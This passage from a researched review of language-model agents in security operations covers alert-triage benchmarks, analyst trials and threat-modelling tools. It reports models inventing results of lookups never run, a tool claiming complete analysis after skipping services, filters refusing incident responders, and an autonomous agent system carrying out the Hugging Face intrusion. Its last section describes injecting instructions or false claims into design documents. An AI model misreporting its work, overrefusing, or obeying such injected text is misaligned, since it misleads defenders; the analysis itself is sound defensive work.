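| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
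| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attack alerts than the full team and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The other roles prevented four needless escalations, which might still justify the extra tokens, because at the same rate they would prevent about 160 in every 10,000 benign alerts. But these differences are only a few alerts, and the only statistically clear one was the harm from leaving out the Judge and letting the Adversary make the final decision.

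The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of its success. They state that a missed attack is much worse than a needless escalation. They also tell the model to try other search terms and time windows when it finds little, and warn that for a scan, the alert's own text may be the only evidence. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's prompts on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. They say that all the set-ups shared the same model, alerts and tools, but not that they shared these instructions. Direct-Prompt was not tested with the same warnings, so the results are good evidence for better instructions but much weaker evidence for a team of agents.

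The choice of model matters at least as much. With all of AIDA's roles in place, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.952 on the 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.656 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098.

### An unusually easy attack to spot

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans of the web server. AIDA caught only one of the other five, which came from a scan for open services and from the intruder's use of a Linux command to gain administrator rights. The high overall score is therefore very weak evidence of how well AIDA catches attacks other than web scans.

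The scans were also easy to separate from ordinary activity. Two detection rules for web server errors account for 220 of the attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A filter that escalated all alerts from those two rules, and only those, would have scored an F1 of 0.989 without reading any evidence, better than AIDA's 0.958. Writing that filter would have required knowing the answers in advance, but simple methods that don't require this also do well on this scenario. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked the scenario's full set of 23,116 Wazuh alerts without a language model. They scored each ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking by the severity level built into each detection rule scored 0.99, and ranking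 by how many alerts a machine produced close together scored 1.00 after rounding.

Those methods don't work as well everywhere. Across eight sets of alerts, Uetz and colleagues found that severity averaged only 0.72, and on data from a working company it did no better than guessing. The methods' results in this scenario therefore show only that it is a poor test of an agent's worth, not that counting can replace an agent. They also make the five original set-ups look worse, because those set-ups missed at least 40% of attack alerts that a simple count would have put near the top of the queue.

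Tsegai and colleagues repeated the test on a second scenario with 337 alerts, about 20 of them from an attack, and AIDA missed one. This attack went further than the first, with passwords and data stolen, but both scenarios come from the same dataset. Uetz and colleagues describe all eight scenarios in this family as having the same environment and attack cases with different settings. *A Modular Framework for Rapidly Building Intrusion Predictors* (2025) reports that all eight follow one sequence of nine attack stages. The second result suggests that AIDA's performance wasn't limited to one recording, but it doesn't show how AIDA would do at another company.

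Although Direct-Prompt missed 40% of the attack alerts, it did not necessarily miss the attack. All 225 alerts belong to one intrusion, and an analyst who opened any of the 134 it escalated might well have found the rest. Some SOCs would not count a scan as an attack unless an intrusion followed. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of network alerts from a US supercomputing centre and put attempts that did no damage, at least 27% of the alerts, in a separate category. Missing an alert does the most harm in the later stages of an attack, when the intruder is already inside, but ALERT-BENCH's main sample contains too few later-stage alerts to measure how often agents miss them.

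### How rare attacks hide the misses

Analysts at the centre Yang and colleagues studied faced between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, and about 0.01% of all alerts were linked to a successful attack. With attacks that rare, a team could use a tool as unreliable as Direct-Prompt for a long time without noticing its mistakes.

Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 come from attacks, already ten times the share at that centre. Its triage tool misses 40% of the attack alerts and escalates 1% of the benign ones. It dismisses 4 attack alerts and about 9,890 benign ones, so 99.96% of its dismissals are correct. When a tool dismisses nearly everything, the share of wrong dismissals is roughly the share of attacks multiplied by the false-negative rate, which here is 0.1% × 40% = 0.04%. The table compares this tool with one that has AIDA's error rates and one that dismisses every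 alert.

| Tool | Attack alerts missed (of 10) | Benign alerts escalated (of 9,990) | Dismissals that are correct | Escalations that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses four in ten | 4 | 100 | 99.96% | 5.7% |
| AIDA's error rates | 0.3 on average | 117 | 99.997% | 7.6% |
| Dismisses everything | 10 | 0 | 99.90% | – |

The share of dismissals that are correct is nearly the same for a tool that misses almost no attacks as for one that misses them all. AIDA's precision was 94.8% on ALERT-BENCH, but it would fall below 8% in this queue, even with the same error rates, because the queue has far more benign alerts per attack.

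Spot checks wouldn't easily reveal the problem either. If analysts reopened 100 of the first tool's 9,894 dismissals at random, they would have about a 4% chance of finding any of the four missed alerts. For an even chance, they would have to reopen almost 1,600. It is much easier to mix alerts from staged attacks into the queue and count how many the tool dismisses, though that measures only the kinds of attack the team thinks to stage.

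Vendors' accuracy figures usually don't show how often agents close alerts that were real attacks. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, writes in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* that its agents' verdicts in its own SOC went from 60% correct to 92% after it gave them more context, including instructions for each detection rule, staff records and analysts' reasons for closing earlier alerts from the same rule. But "correct" here means that the verdict agreed with the analyst's, and the analyst could see the agent's verdict first and accept it with one click. The figure also doesn't separate missed attacks from needless escalations. Giving agents past cases may even make rare attacks easier to miss. Elastic gives the example of a rule for which 48 of 50 alerts were false positives. An agent that relies on that history will usually be right, but it may wrongly close one of the other two.

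### Newer models and checks that never ran

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better on ALERT-BENCH. But evidence from outside security suggests that models still tend to close cases too early. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) gave models case files from accident and vehicle-defect investigations. The models had to request evidence and then either state a cause or leave the case open. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model than GPT-4.1, identified the right cause in 84% of cases. However, another language model graded the answers and judged that 91% of them presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. Gemini also closed 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined.

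Bi and colleagues then removed the evidence that supported a conclusion and compared the effect with removing the same number of other items. Gemini closed cases only 7 percentage points less often without the supporting evidence than without the other items. The difference was 26 points for a 9-billion-parameter model they had trained on worked investigations, so training can make a model depend more on its evidence. But that model also left open more than half of the cases it should have closed, which would mean many more escalations in a SOC.

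A model may also report the result of a check it never ran. Elastic found this when it tested models on a staged intrusion in its own product. One task was to look up a suspicious file on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. Elastic gave the file the digital fingerprint of a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design, so the right answer was always "malicious". Some models gave a confident verdict, occasionally that the file was clean, without calling VirusTotal.

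An agent can also invent the result of a lookup it never ran. This differs from the empty-search error, where the agent does search but misreads the result. An analyst who sees only the final report cannot tell an invented result from a real one, but the log of tool calls shows whether the lookup happened. Elastic therefore grades the log along with the answer, and a plausible answer without the necessary tool calls can score no more than 6 out of 10. AIDA's Adversary similarly compares the facts in a verdict with the recorded evidence. Elastic doesn't report how often models invented results, and its test uses only 21 prompts, all about a single intrusion. Because that intrusion is real, the test is also weak evidence of how models handle benign alerts.

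Elastic's scores suggest that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at triage. Its current *Large language model performance matrix for Elastic Security* gives Claude Opus 5 a 9 for alert analysis and GPT-6 Astra a 4, and advises against using a model for any task on which it scores 5 or below. GPT-4.1 scored 5 in the earlier edition, so its results on ALERT-BENCH may overstate or understate how well a newer model would do, depending on which one a team uses. The scores are not very stable, though. GPT-5.2's score fell from 8 to 4 between the two editions, and each alert analysis score is based on only three prompts.

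## How analysts perform with these tools

The tests described so far let the model reach a verdict alone, but in many SOCs an analyst still reviews it. A tool can change how fast analysts work, how often they are right, and whether they notice when the tool is wrong. For example, an analyst who trusts a usually reliable tool will save time and make fewer mistakes on ordinary alerts, but may accept the tool's rare errors.

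### Time saved on real tickets

In a February 2026 workshop paper, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed an agent on real work. Two of the researchers took entry-level jobs in a university SOC that employs students as tier 1 analysts. They found that much of the work was copying details between systems, so they built the agent to do it. The agent searches the logs, checks outside addresses on VirusTotal, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report for the analyst to review.

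The two researchers then worked through eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent. A second look at a ticket is usually quicker, so they did four by hand first and four with the agent first. The averages below are calculated from their reported times.

| Order | By hand | With the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 min | 6.9 min | 56% |
| Agent first (4 tickets) | 10.4 min | 10.0 min | 4% |
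| All 8 tickets | 13.1 min | 8.5 min | 36% |

Banstola and colleagues report a time saving of about 40%, slightly more than their own measurements show. Counting only the first look at each ticket, the average was 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a saving of 37%, though these were different tickets. One ticket took over four minutes longer with the agent. The researchers attribute this to the order, because they used the agent first and had to work out how to decode some network data, which they already knew how to do when they repeated the ticket by hand. This explanation is reasonable, but the same effect favours the agent on the four tickets where it came second.

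A saving of about a third is therefore plausible for these tickets, but it may not hold for other analysts. Only the two people who built the agent tested it, a bias they acknowledge, and none of the student analysts used it.

The researchers also did not report how many verdicts were right. In one case, the agent judged a SQL injection alert to be a real attack based on the alert's wording and VirusTotal results, and recommended isolating the machine. The analyst told it to check the traffic, which turned out to be a request for an image with "Reverse" in its file name. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false positive. An analyst who accepted the first report would have finished sooner, and so would have scored better on time alone despite the mistake.

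### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a much larger trial. Microsoft ran it to test its own product, an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report to their security team. Bono randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups and asked each to classify 25 emails as malicious or not. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top of the queue. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had set it.

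The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors to see how analysts would respond. He reversed some verdicts and replaced the agent's reasons with plausible ones for the wrong answer. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

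According to Bono, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure combines the analysts' answers on emails that the agent classified as malicious with the agent's own verdicts on the rest, as if no person had read those. Nobody in the trial worked this way, but Microsoft's product does close the emails it judges harmless without review.

Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the emails that analysts can skip and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. About 12% of the emails in the set were malicious, so a perfect agent would remove the other 88% from the queue. He calculated that the gain would fall to 5.0 times for an agent with 80% precision and recall, which he says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. For the same agent, the gain would be 3.1 times if 20% of the emails were malicious.

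The analysts who saw the verdicts read the whole queue. They finished in 11% less time than the control group, although they spent 53% longer on each malicious email. The 11% difference could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that an agent saves time if analysts skip the emails it clears, but not that it makes them faster when they review everything.

The accuracy results depend on the same assumption. The F1 score rose from 0.53 without the agent to 0.93 with it, largely because the agent had raised no false alarms on this set for analysts to confirm. With an agent whose precision and recall were both 80%, F1 would be 0.77. Analysts would see 80% of the malicious emails and correctly identify 88% of those, so the team would catch about 70% overall, compared with 79% for the control group.

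After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the loss at 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. He concludes that the agent makes analysts more productive without reducing protection, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. When he set out the question, he gave 3 points either way as an example of an acceptable difference, and his p-value is compatible with a loss of roughly 15 points. The trial shows that the agent reduces false alarms, but leaves open whether more phishing would get through.

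### When the agent wrongly says an email is harmless

The planted errors test whether analysts notice the agent's mistakes. The table gives the share of analysts whose verdict matched the agent's. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts reach the same verdict on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
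| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Each analyst reviewed one malicious email that the agent had wrongly called harmless. Of the analysts who saw the agent's verdict, 46% (about 26 of 56) missed the attack, compared with 17% (about 9 of 52) of the control group. Seeing a "malicious" verdict had no clear effect, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Bono writes that analysts did not simply "rubber stamp" the agent's verdicts, but his evidence supports this only for "malicious" verdicts.

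Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. A false "harmless" verdict can lead to both at once, because the analyst accepts a wrong answer and overlooks an attack.

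The analysts had some reason to trust the agent, because Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and this was true of the queue they received. At the rates in the table, an analyst working through the 20 emails labelled harmless would have raised about four fewer false alarms with the agent than without it and missed 0.29 more attacks, or about one more missed attack for every 14 false alarms avoided. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. Trusting the agent was therefore worthwhile under the trial's rules, but it may not be in a SOC, where one missed email can let an intruder in.

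The planted errors may also have been harder or easier to catch than real ones. Bono made sure that the false explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails, whereas a real agent's might. But a real agent probably fails more often on emails that people also find difficult. The analysts had never used this agent, and the trial paid them for speed as well as accuracy, which probably discouraged careful checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The 46% should not be taken as a rate for SOCs in general.

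Of the analysts who saw the agent wrongly call an email harmless, 54% rejected the verdict. At that rate, having analysts review every email would raise the share of attacks caught with the less accurate agent from 70% to about 81%, but they would once again have to read the whole queue, which would remove most of the time saving. Bono nevertheless concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent calls harmless, because they would usually agree with it.

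### Why explanations do not always help

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations given with an answer increased over-reliance, though they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. This may be why Bono's analysts treated the two verdicts differently. In one of his examples, the agent labels an email malicious because it imitates a notice from the document-signing service DocuSign and links to an unrelated site. An analyst can check that link quickly. In another, the agent reports that it found no evidence of phishing, which an analyst can confirm only by repeating most of the investigation.

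A team can reduce over-reliance by asking analysts to decide before they see the model's verdict. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it works in AI-assisted decisions. However, analysts must still investigate the alert to reach their own verdict. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) adds that cognitive forcing can also lead people to rely on the system too little. Bono did not test cognitive forcing.

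*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 security operations centre staff from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. As they handed more work to the models, their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks that analysts miss because they rely too much on the models. Most valued the models for repetitive tasks such as writing reports, but did not think they were ready for detection or incident analysis. They also felt that competitors left them little choice but to adopt the models.

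Over-reliance unsurprisingly came up, since the interviewers had put it on a list of five risks to discuss. Participants also kept raising prompt injection and the poisoning of training data, which the interviewers had left out because the list was meant to cover consequences rather than methods of attack.

### What analysts ask for

Analysts who are free to choose how they use a language model rarely ask it for a judgement. Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, and used the model during live investigations. About 31% of the queries were about commands, mostly asking what a particular command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% concerned code or search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a judgement, such as whether something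 was malicious.

Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 usually had too little context to judge an alert, though it could explain a command. It ran in a separate browser window with no access to the SOC's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Analysts may behave differently with an agent that searches the logs and begins its report with a verdict. An explanation alone can also decide a case, because an analyst may close the alert if the model describes a malicious command as routine maintenance.

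Use of the model grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, which suggests that some analysts found it helpful. But participation was voluntary, 34 of the 45 analysts made little use of it, and one person sent about 600 queries. Thirteen analysts stopped using it within two months. Most of them showed no sign of frustration, though one left after two wrong answers in a row. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the model made investigations faster or more accurate. In *AI cybersecurity study*, CSIRO, the Australian research agency that took part, announces a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' own accounts.

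Analysts can learn from experience where a tool fails, provided they can see its mistakes. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC and built tools with its staff. One tool wrote SIEM searches. Its first version could not read the alert under investigation, so it filled the searches with generic or invented values, and analysts complained. After the researchers added a box for log data and collected examples from the analysts' own work, the analysts used the tool more often.

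This is encouraging evidence about adoption, but the researchers studied tools they had built, and the reported time savings were based on users' impressions. Analysts could also see when a search was badly written, but they may get no sign that an attack was wrongly dismissed.

Errors in text written by a model can be similarly hard to notice. Hahn and colleagues describe an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that the model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Working with the model could make analysts' summaries clearer, more consistent and easier to write. A manager who reads only the summary probably can't spot missing details that an analyst who knows the incident could catch.

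### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a data-processing machine, stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agents, but OpenAI reported in August that they were probably its own.

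Hugging Face reports using language models both to detect an intrusion and to investigate it. The company already used them to triage its telemetry, and a combination of signals from that system revealed the intrusion. Staff then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the intruder had done. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

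The team had first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. To analyse the log, the team had to send these models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face says the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and ran it on the company's own machines. This also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

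Jajodia and colleagues had run into similar refusals when testing GPT-5, but those only delayed an experiment. During an intrusion, a refusal can slow the response when the team has the least time to spare. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and says that it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models. A team that tests a commercial model only on ordinary alerts may not discover the refusals until a serious incident.

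Hugging Face wrote this account itself and published it while still investigating whether the intruder had reached customer data. The account omits which models refused, how staff checked the agents' timeline, and how many false alarms the triage system raises. The saving from days to hours is an estimate, since nobody did the same analysis by hand. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open-weight models, which it hosts.

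The disclosure doesn't specify how long the intruder was active before staff responded. Among other changes, the company later ensured that a serious signal alerts a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruder had moved through the clusters over a weekend, so the triage system may have detected the attack before anyone was there to read its warning.

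## Threat modelling with language models

Threat modelling works from a system's design instead of from alerts. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, a workshop talk by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, sets out the four questions a team has to answer: what it is building, what can go wrong, what it will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Language models help mainly with listing what can go wrong, though tools now offer help with the other questions.

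### A small web shop

Suppose a team is designing a web shop. A customer signs in through a login service and places an order, which the web application stores in a database. The customer then pays on an outside payment company's website, and the company sends the shop a notice that the payment has gone through. When the notice arrives, the shop ships the goods.

The team first draws a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the team's control, here the customer and the payment company. Processes are running programs, here the web application and the login service. The database is a data store. Data flows are the connections between these elements. The web application exchanges data with the customer, the login service, the database and the payment company, and the login service also uses the database, which makes five flows. The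 team then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system with different levels of trust. Customer requests and payment notices both cross the boundary between the internet and the shop's systems.

Next, the team applies the STRIDE checklist, which dates from 1999 and has six threat types. *STRIDESEA* (Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues, 2025) pairs each type with the security property it violates. The table's last column follows a standard mapping that Verreydt and colleagues reproduce.

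| Threat type | Property violated | Example in the shop | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone signs in as another customer | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the price of an order | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies placing an order, and no record proves it | External entities, processes |
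| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads customers' addresses | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests stops customers signing in | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer gains an administrator's powers | Processes |

For the shop's ten elements, the mapping gives 34 combinations: 4 for the external entities, 12 for the processes, 3 for the database and 15 for the data flows. Many will turn out to be unimportant, but somebody has to consider each one. Real systems have far more than ten elements. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) notes that methods like STRIDE require significant manual effort and expert knowledge.

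The team then ranks the threats and chooses mitigations, starting with the most serious. One common ranking method, DREAD, scores each threat for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Jawad and colleagues call it time-consuming and highly subjective, because the analyst has to make assumptions about all five factors for every threat.

### What a model does and what it needs

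Software could list threats long before language models. The Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool and OWASP Threat Dragon both work from a diagram and a fixed library of threats. According to *ThreatForest* (2026), Threat Dragon suggests "canned" threats based on the type of each element and the trust boundaries that data crosses. Such a tool might report only that a user "can be spoofed". Verreydt and colleagues contrast this with a threat that a language model generated for a face-recognition app, in which an attacker holds up a high-quality photograph or video of the legitimate user.

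*STRIDE GPT*, a publicly available tool, uses a language model to attempt many of the steps in threat modelling. The user describes the application, including how people sign in, whether it faces the internet and whether it handles sensitive data. The tool also accepts architecture diagrams and can explore a code repository by itself. It drafts a data flow diagram, which the user can correct before the model uses it, and then lists threats, suggests mitigations and assigns DREAD scores. The model now makes the assumptions about damage and likelihood that these scores depend on.

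Larger organisations may want to give the model more than a description. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, propose a tool that retrieves requirements, design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models. They expect difficulties with company-specific terms and inconsistent diagram styles. They also warn that too much material can obscure an important detail or exceed the model's input limit, so that some is cut off.

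Given the description of the web shop, a model could point out that anyone who finds the address where the shop receives payment notices could send a false notice and get goods without paying. It might recommend that the shop verify the payment company's digital signature on every notice before shipping. This description would meet the three criteria that Verreydt and colleagues propose for a useful threat description, because it identifies a design flaw and a fix, explains why the flaw matters, and fits the particular system.

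The same model might also list password guessing as a threat and recommend that the shop limit login attempts. That is correct, but it applies to every system with a login, and the team almost certainly knows it. In an experiment by Verreydt and colleagues, ChatGPT produced similar advice about attackers who might repeatedly try different "feature vectors", the numbers that represent a face, and recommended limiting the attempts. STRIDE GPT listed logging sign-in attempts as a threat, although logging is a countermeasure.

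Suppose the shop copies its database every night to a test server that outside contractors can use. If nobody mentions the copy in the description, the model can't report that a contractor could steal customer data from it. The model might give generic advice to protect backups, but the team could reasonably think they had already done so. An experienced colleague might know about the test server or ask the person who does.

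A tool that reads the code can find some facts that a description leaves out, but it can also skip parts of the system. STRIDE GPT's release notes report that an earlier version planned its analysis from a sample of files chosen in alphabetical order. On a practice application with six services, it left two out of the plan and still reported that the analysis was complete. It also failed to distinguish parts of the system where its analysis had crashed from parts where it had found no threats. The developers have fixed both faults, but a user of the earlier version would have had little reason to suspect either.

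### Putting known threats into categories

In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) tested language models on a narrow part of threat modelling, classifying threats that someone has already found. They chose six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which STRIDE categories applied to each. The models answered with and without four worked examples, and with and without internet search. Average accuracy rose from 63% with neither to 71% with both.

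These results are worse than they look. Six threats and six categories make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the correct answer is yes for only 14 of them, so a model that never chose a category would have been 61% accurate. The F1 score ignores correct noes, and it averaged 0.52 in the weakest set-up. The examples also gave away some of the answers. When the models had examples but no internet search, they all classified one threat perfectly, but one of the examples described a very similar threat with the same answer.

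Some of the models' "errors" are debatable. In every set-up, every model classified the impersonation of a network component to which users send their identifiers as spoofing. This was marked wrong because the answer key is based only on the user's loss of private information. Yet Jawad and colleagues, who include Matrawy, give impersonating a user or device as their example of spoofing. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that other classifications may be valid. They also gave the models only the name of each threat, without specifying whose point of view to take.

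The more worrying mistake concerned eavesdropping on a network link. Almost every answer listed only information disclosure, but the answer key also includes spoofing and tampering, because an eavesdropper can use what they learn to impersonate someone or alter data. A model that stops at the first consequence could underestimate a threat in the web shop too. It might report a stolen staff password as a loss of confidential data without mentioning that the thief could use it to mark unpaid orders as paid.

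AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy suggest further training on telecommunications data as a remedy. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) compares models further trained on telecommunications or cybersecurity data with their general counterparts on the same kind of 5G task. It concludes that more training data and larger models aren't enough for reliable threat modelling.

### Comparing models with experts

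*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic test because it gives the model a whole system. Security engineers prepared threat models for 100 systems designed for Amazon's cloud, AWS. The researchers gave six language models the code that sets up each system and measured recall, here the share of the engineers' entries that also appeared in the model's output. The table shows the results when the models also received a diagram written as code and three worked examples. OWASP Top 10 is a list of common web security risks, ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and CWE is a catalogue of software weaknesses.

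| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | ATT&CK | CWE | AWS services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 90.0% | 49.9% | 39.1% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.7% | 74.8% | 41.0% | 31.1% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9% | 85.1% | 47.4% | 32.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.8% | 71.8% | 42.3% | 27.9% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.6% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 7.1% | 12.1% |

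The near-perfect STRIDE scores mean little. STRIDE has only six categories, and recall doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a tool that listed all six for every system would score 100%. The ATT&CK and CWE scores are more informative because those catalogues are far larger and more specific. Even GPT-4.1 missed half of the attack techniques the experts listed, about 60% of the weaknesses and 44% of the AWS services. Some of these misses could be differences in labelling, since two people can reasonably file the same flaw under different codes.

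Extra material did not always help. Claude 3.5 Haiku's STRIDE score fell from 57.6% without worked examples to 19.6% with them. Munshi and colleagues attribute the drop to small models inventing more when they receive more context.

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts, for two applications that identify people by biometrics, such as a face. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but performance was low overall, and the tools were particularly poor at finding the threats that experts had found. The prompt affected the results about as much as the ability of the underlying model. A program matched the threats by similarity of meaning, which made it possible to compare so many lists but may have missed matches that a person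 would accept.

Newer results look much better, though by a different measure. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used two practice applications deliberately built with known flaws, so it did not need an expert's threat model. The researchers listed seven flaws in AzureGoat and 63 in VulnBank, an imitation bank. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable. The researchers compared Microsoft's rule-based tool with their own, ThreMoLIA, which Jedrzejewski and colleagues had proposed and which used GPT-5.

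| Tool and input | AzureGoat flaws covered (of 7) | VulnBank flaws covered (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, some extra documentation | – | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, more documentation | – | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two combined | – | 58 |

Adamov and colleagues' main comparison uses ThreMoLIA's best results, which covered 65 of the 70 flaws, against 39 for Microsoft's tool. The 65 combines two VulnBank set-ups with documentation that Microsoft's tool didn't receive. With comparable input, ThreMoLIA covered 53, still a clear lead. Microsoft's tool missed all ten VulnBank flaws that concerned an AI customer-support feature, so part of the difference reflects how current its library is. The tool did find all the session-management and client-side flaws.

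These results don't necessarily contradict those of Mollaeefar and colleagues. A practice application is designed to teach well-known kinds of mistake, which probably appear many times in a language model's training data, while an expert examining a biometric system may think of attacks that are specific to it. The two practice applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data. Adamov and colleagues renamed them to make them harder to recognise, but a model might still recognise the design. Their study is good evidence that a language model can find many common flaws from a diagram, but weaker evidence that it can find the unusual ones, for which a team most needs an expert.

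### Scoring without a complete list

Nobody can list every possible attack on a system, so threat models are usually judged against an expert's list. Experts overlook threats, disagree, and work at different levels of detail, so a tool may lose marks for finding a threat the expert missed. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports that models tested on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats also found plausible threats that weren't on the list, which strict scoring would count as false alarms.

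Known flaws can show what a tool missed, but not whether its other suggestions were any good. Adamov and colleagues removed threats that a language model judged to be invented and counted the rest as valid if they fitted the chosen framework, even if they matched no known flaw. They reason that a system has no upper limit on the number of valid threats, which is fair in principle. But under this rule a tool can improve its score by listing more threats, and the researchers acknowledge that high coverage can come with irrelevant ones.

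A list of 300 threats might cover every flaw and still be useless to a team with time to investigate 20. Unlike triage, threat modelling has no standard measure of the effort needed to review suggestions. A fair evaluation would have to report how long reviewers took and how many suggestions led to a design change, as well as how many known flaws the tool found. None of the evaluations above reports review time or design changes. A team can get some of this information by running a tool on an older system with known weaknesses and recording which suggestions its engineers would have acted on.

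### Manipulated design documents

An attacker who can add to the material a threat-modelling tool reads may be able to make the tool omit a threat. Design documents, code comments, diagrams and the documentation of third-party software packages can all carry instructions to the model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that any type of content a model can read, including images such as architecture diagrams, is a possible route for injection.

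A false claim in the text may be enough, even without an instruction. In the web shop example, the guide for the software package that receives payment notices could wrongly claim that the package checks every signature. A model that relied on the guide could then reasonably drop the false payment notice from its list. A human reviewer might make the same mistake, so the attack isn't specific to language models. A rule-based tool that works only from the diagram would be unaffected because it doesn't read the guide.

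Such an attacker usually needs more access than one who targets logs, because few outsiders can edit a company's design documents. The attacker is more likely to be an insider, a supplier, someone with a stolen account, or a contributor to an outside package that the company uses. Tools that explore whole code repositories make an attack by a package contributor more plausible, because a repository often contains files that nobody in the company wrote.

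No published study appears to have measured injection attacks on a threat-modelling tool. Researchers have measured them on tools that read logs, but those rates don't apply to threat modelling because log entries and design documents differ in who writes them and what the model has to do with them.

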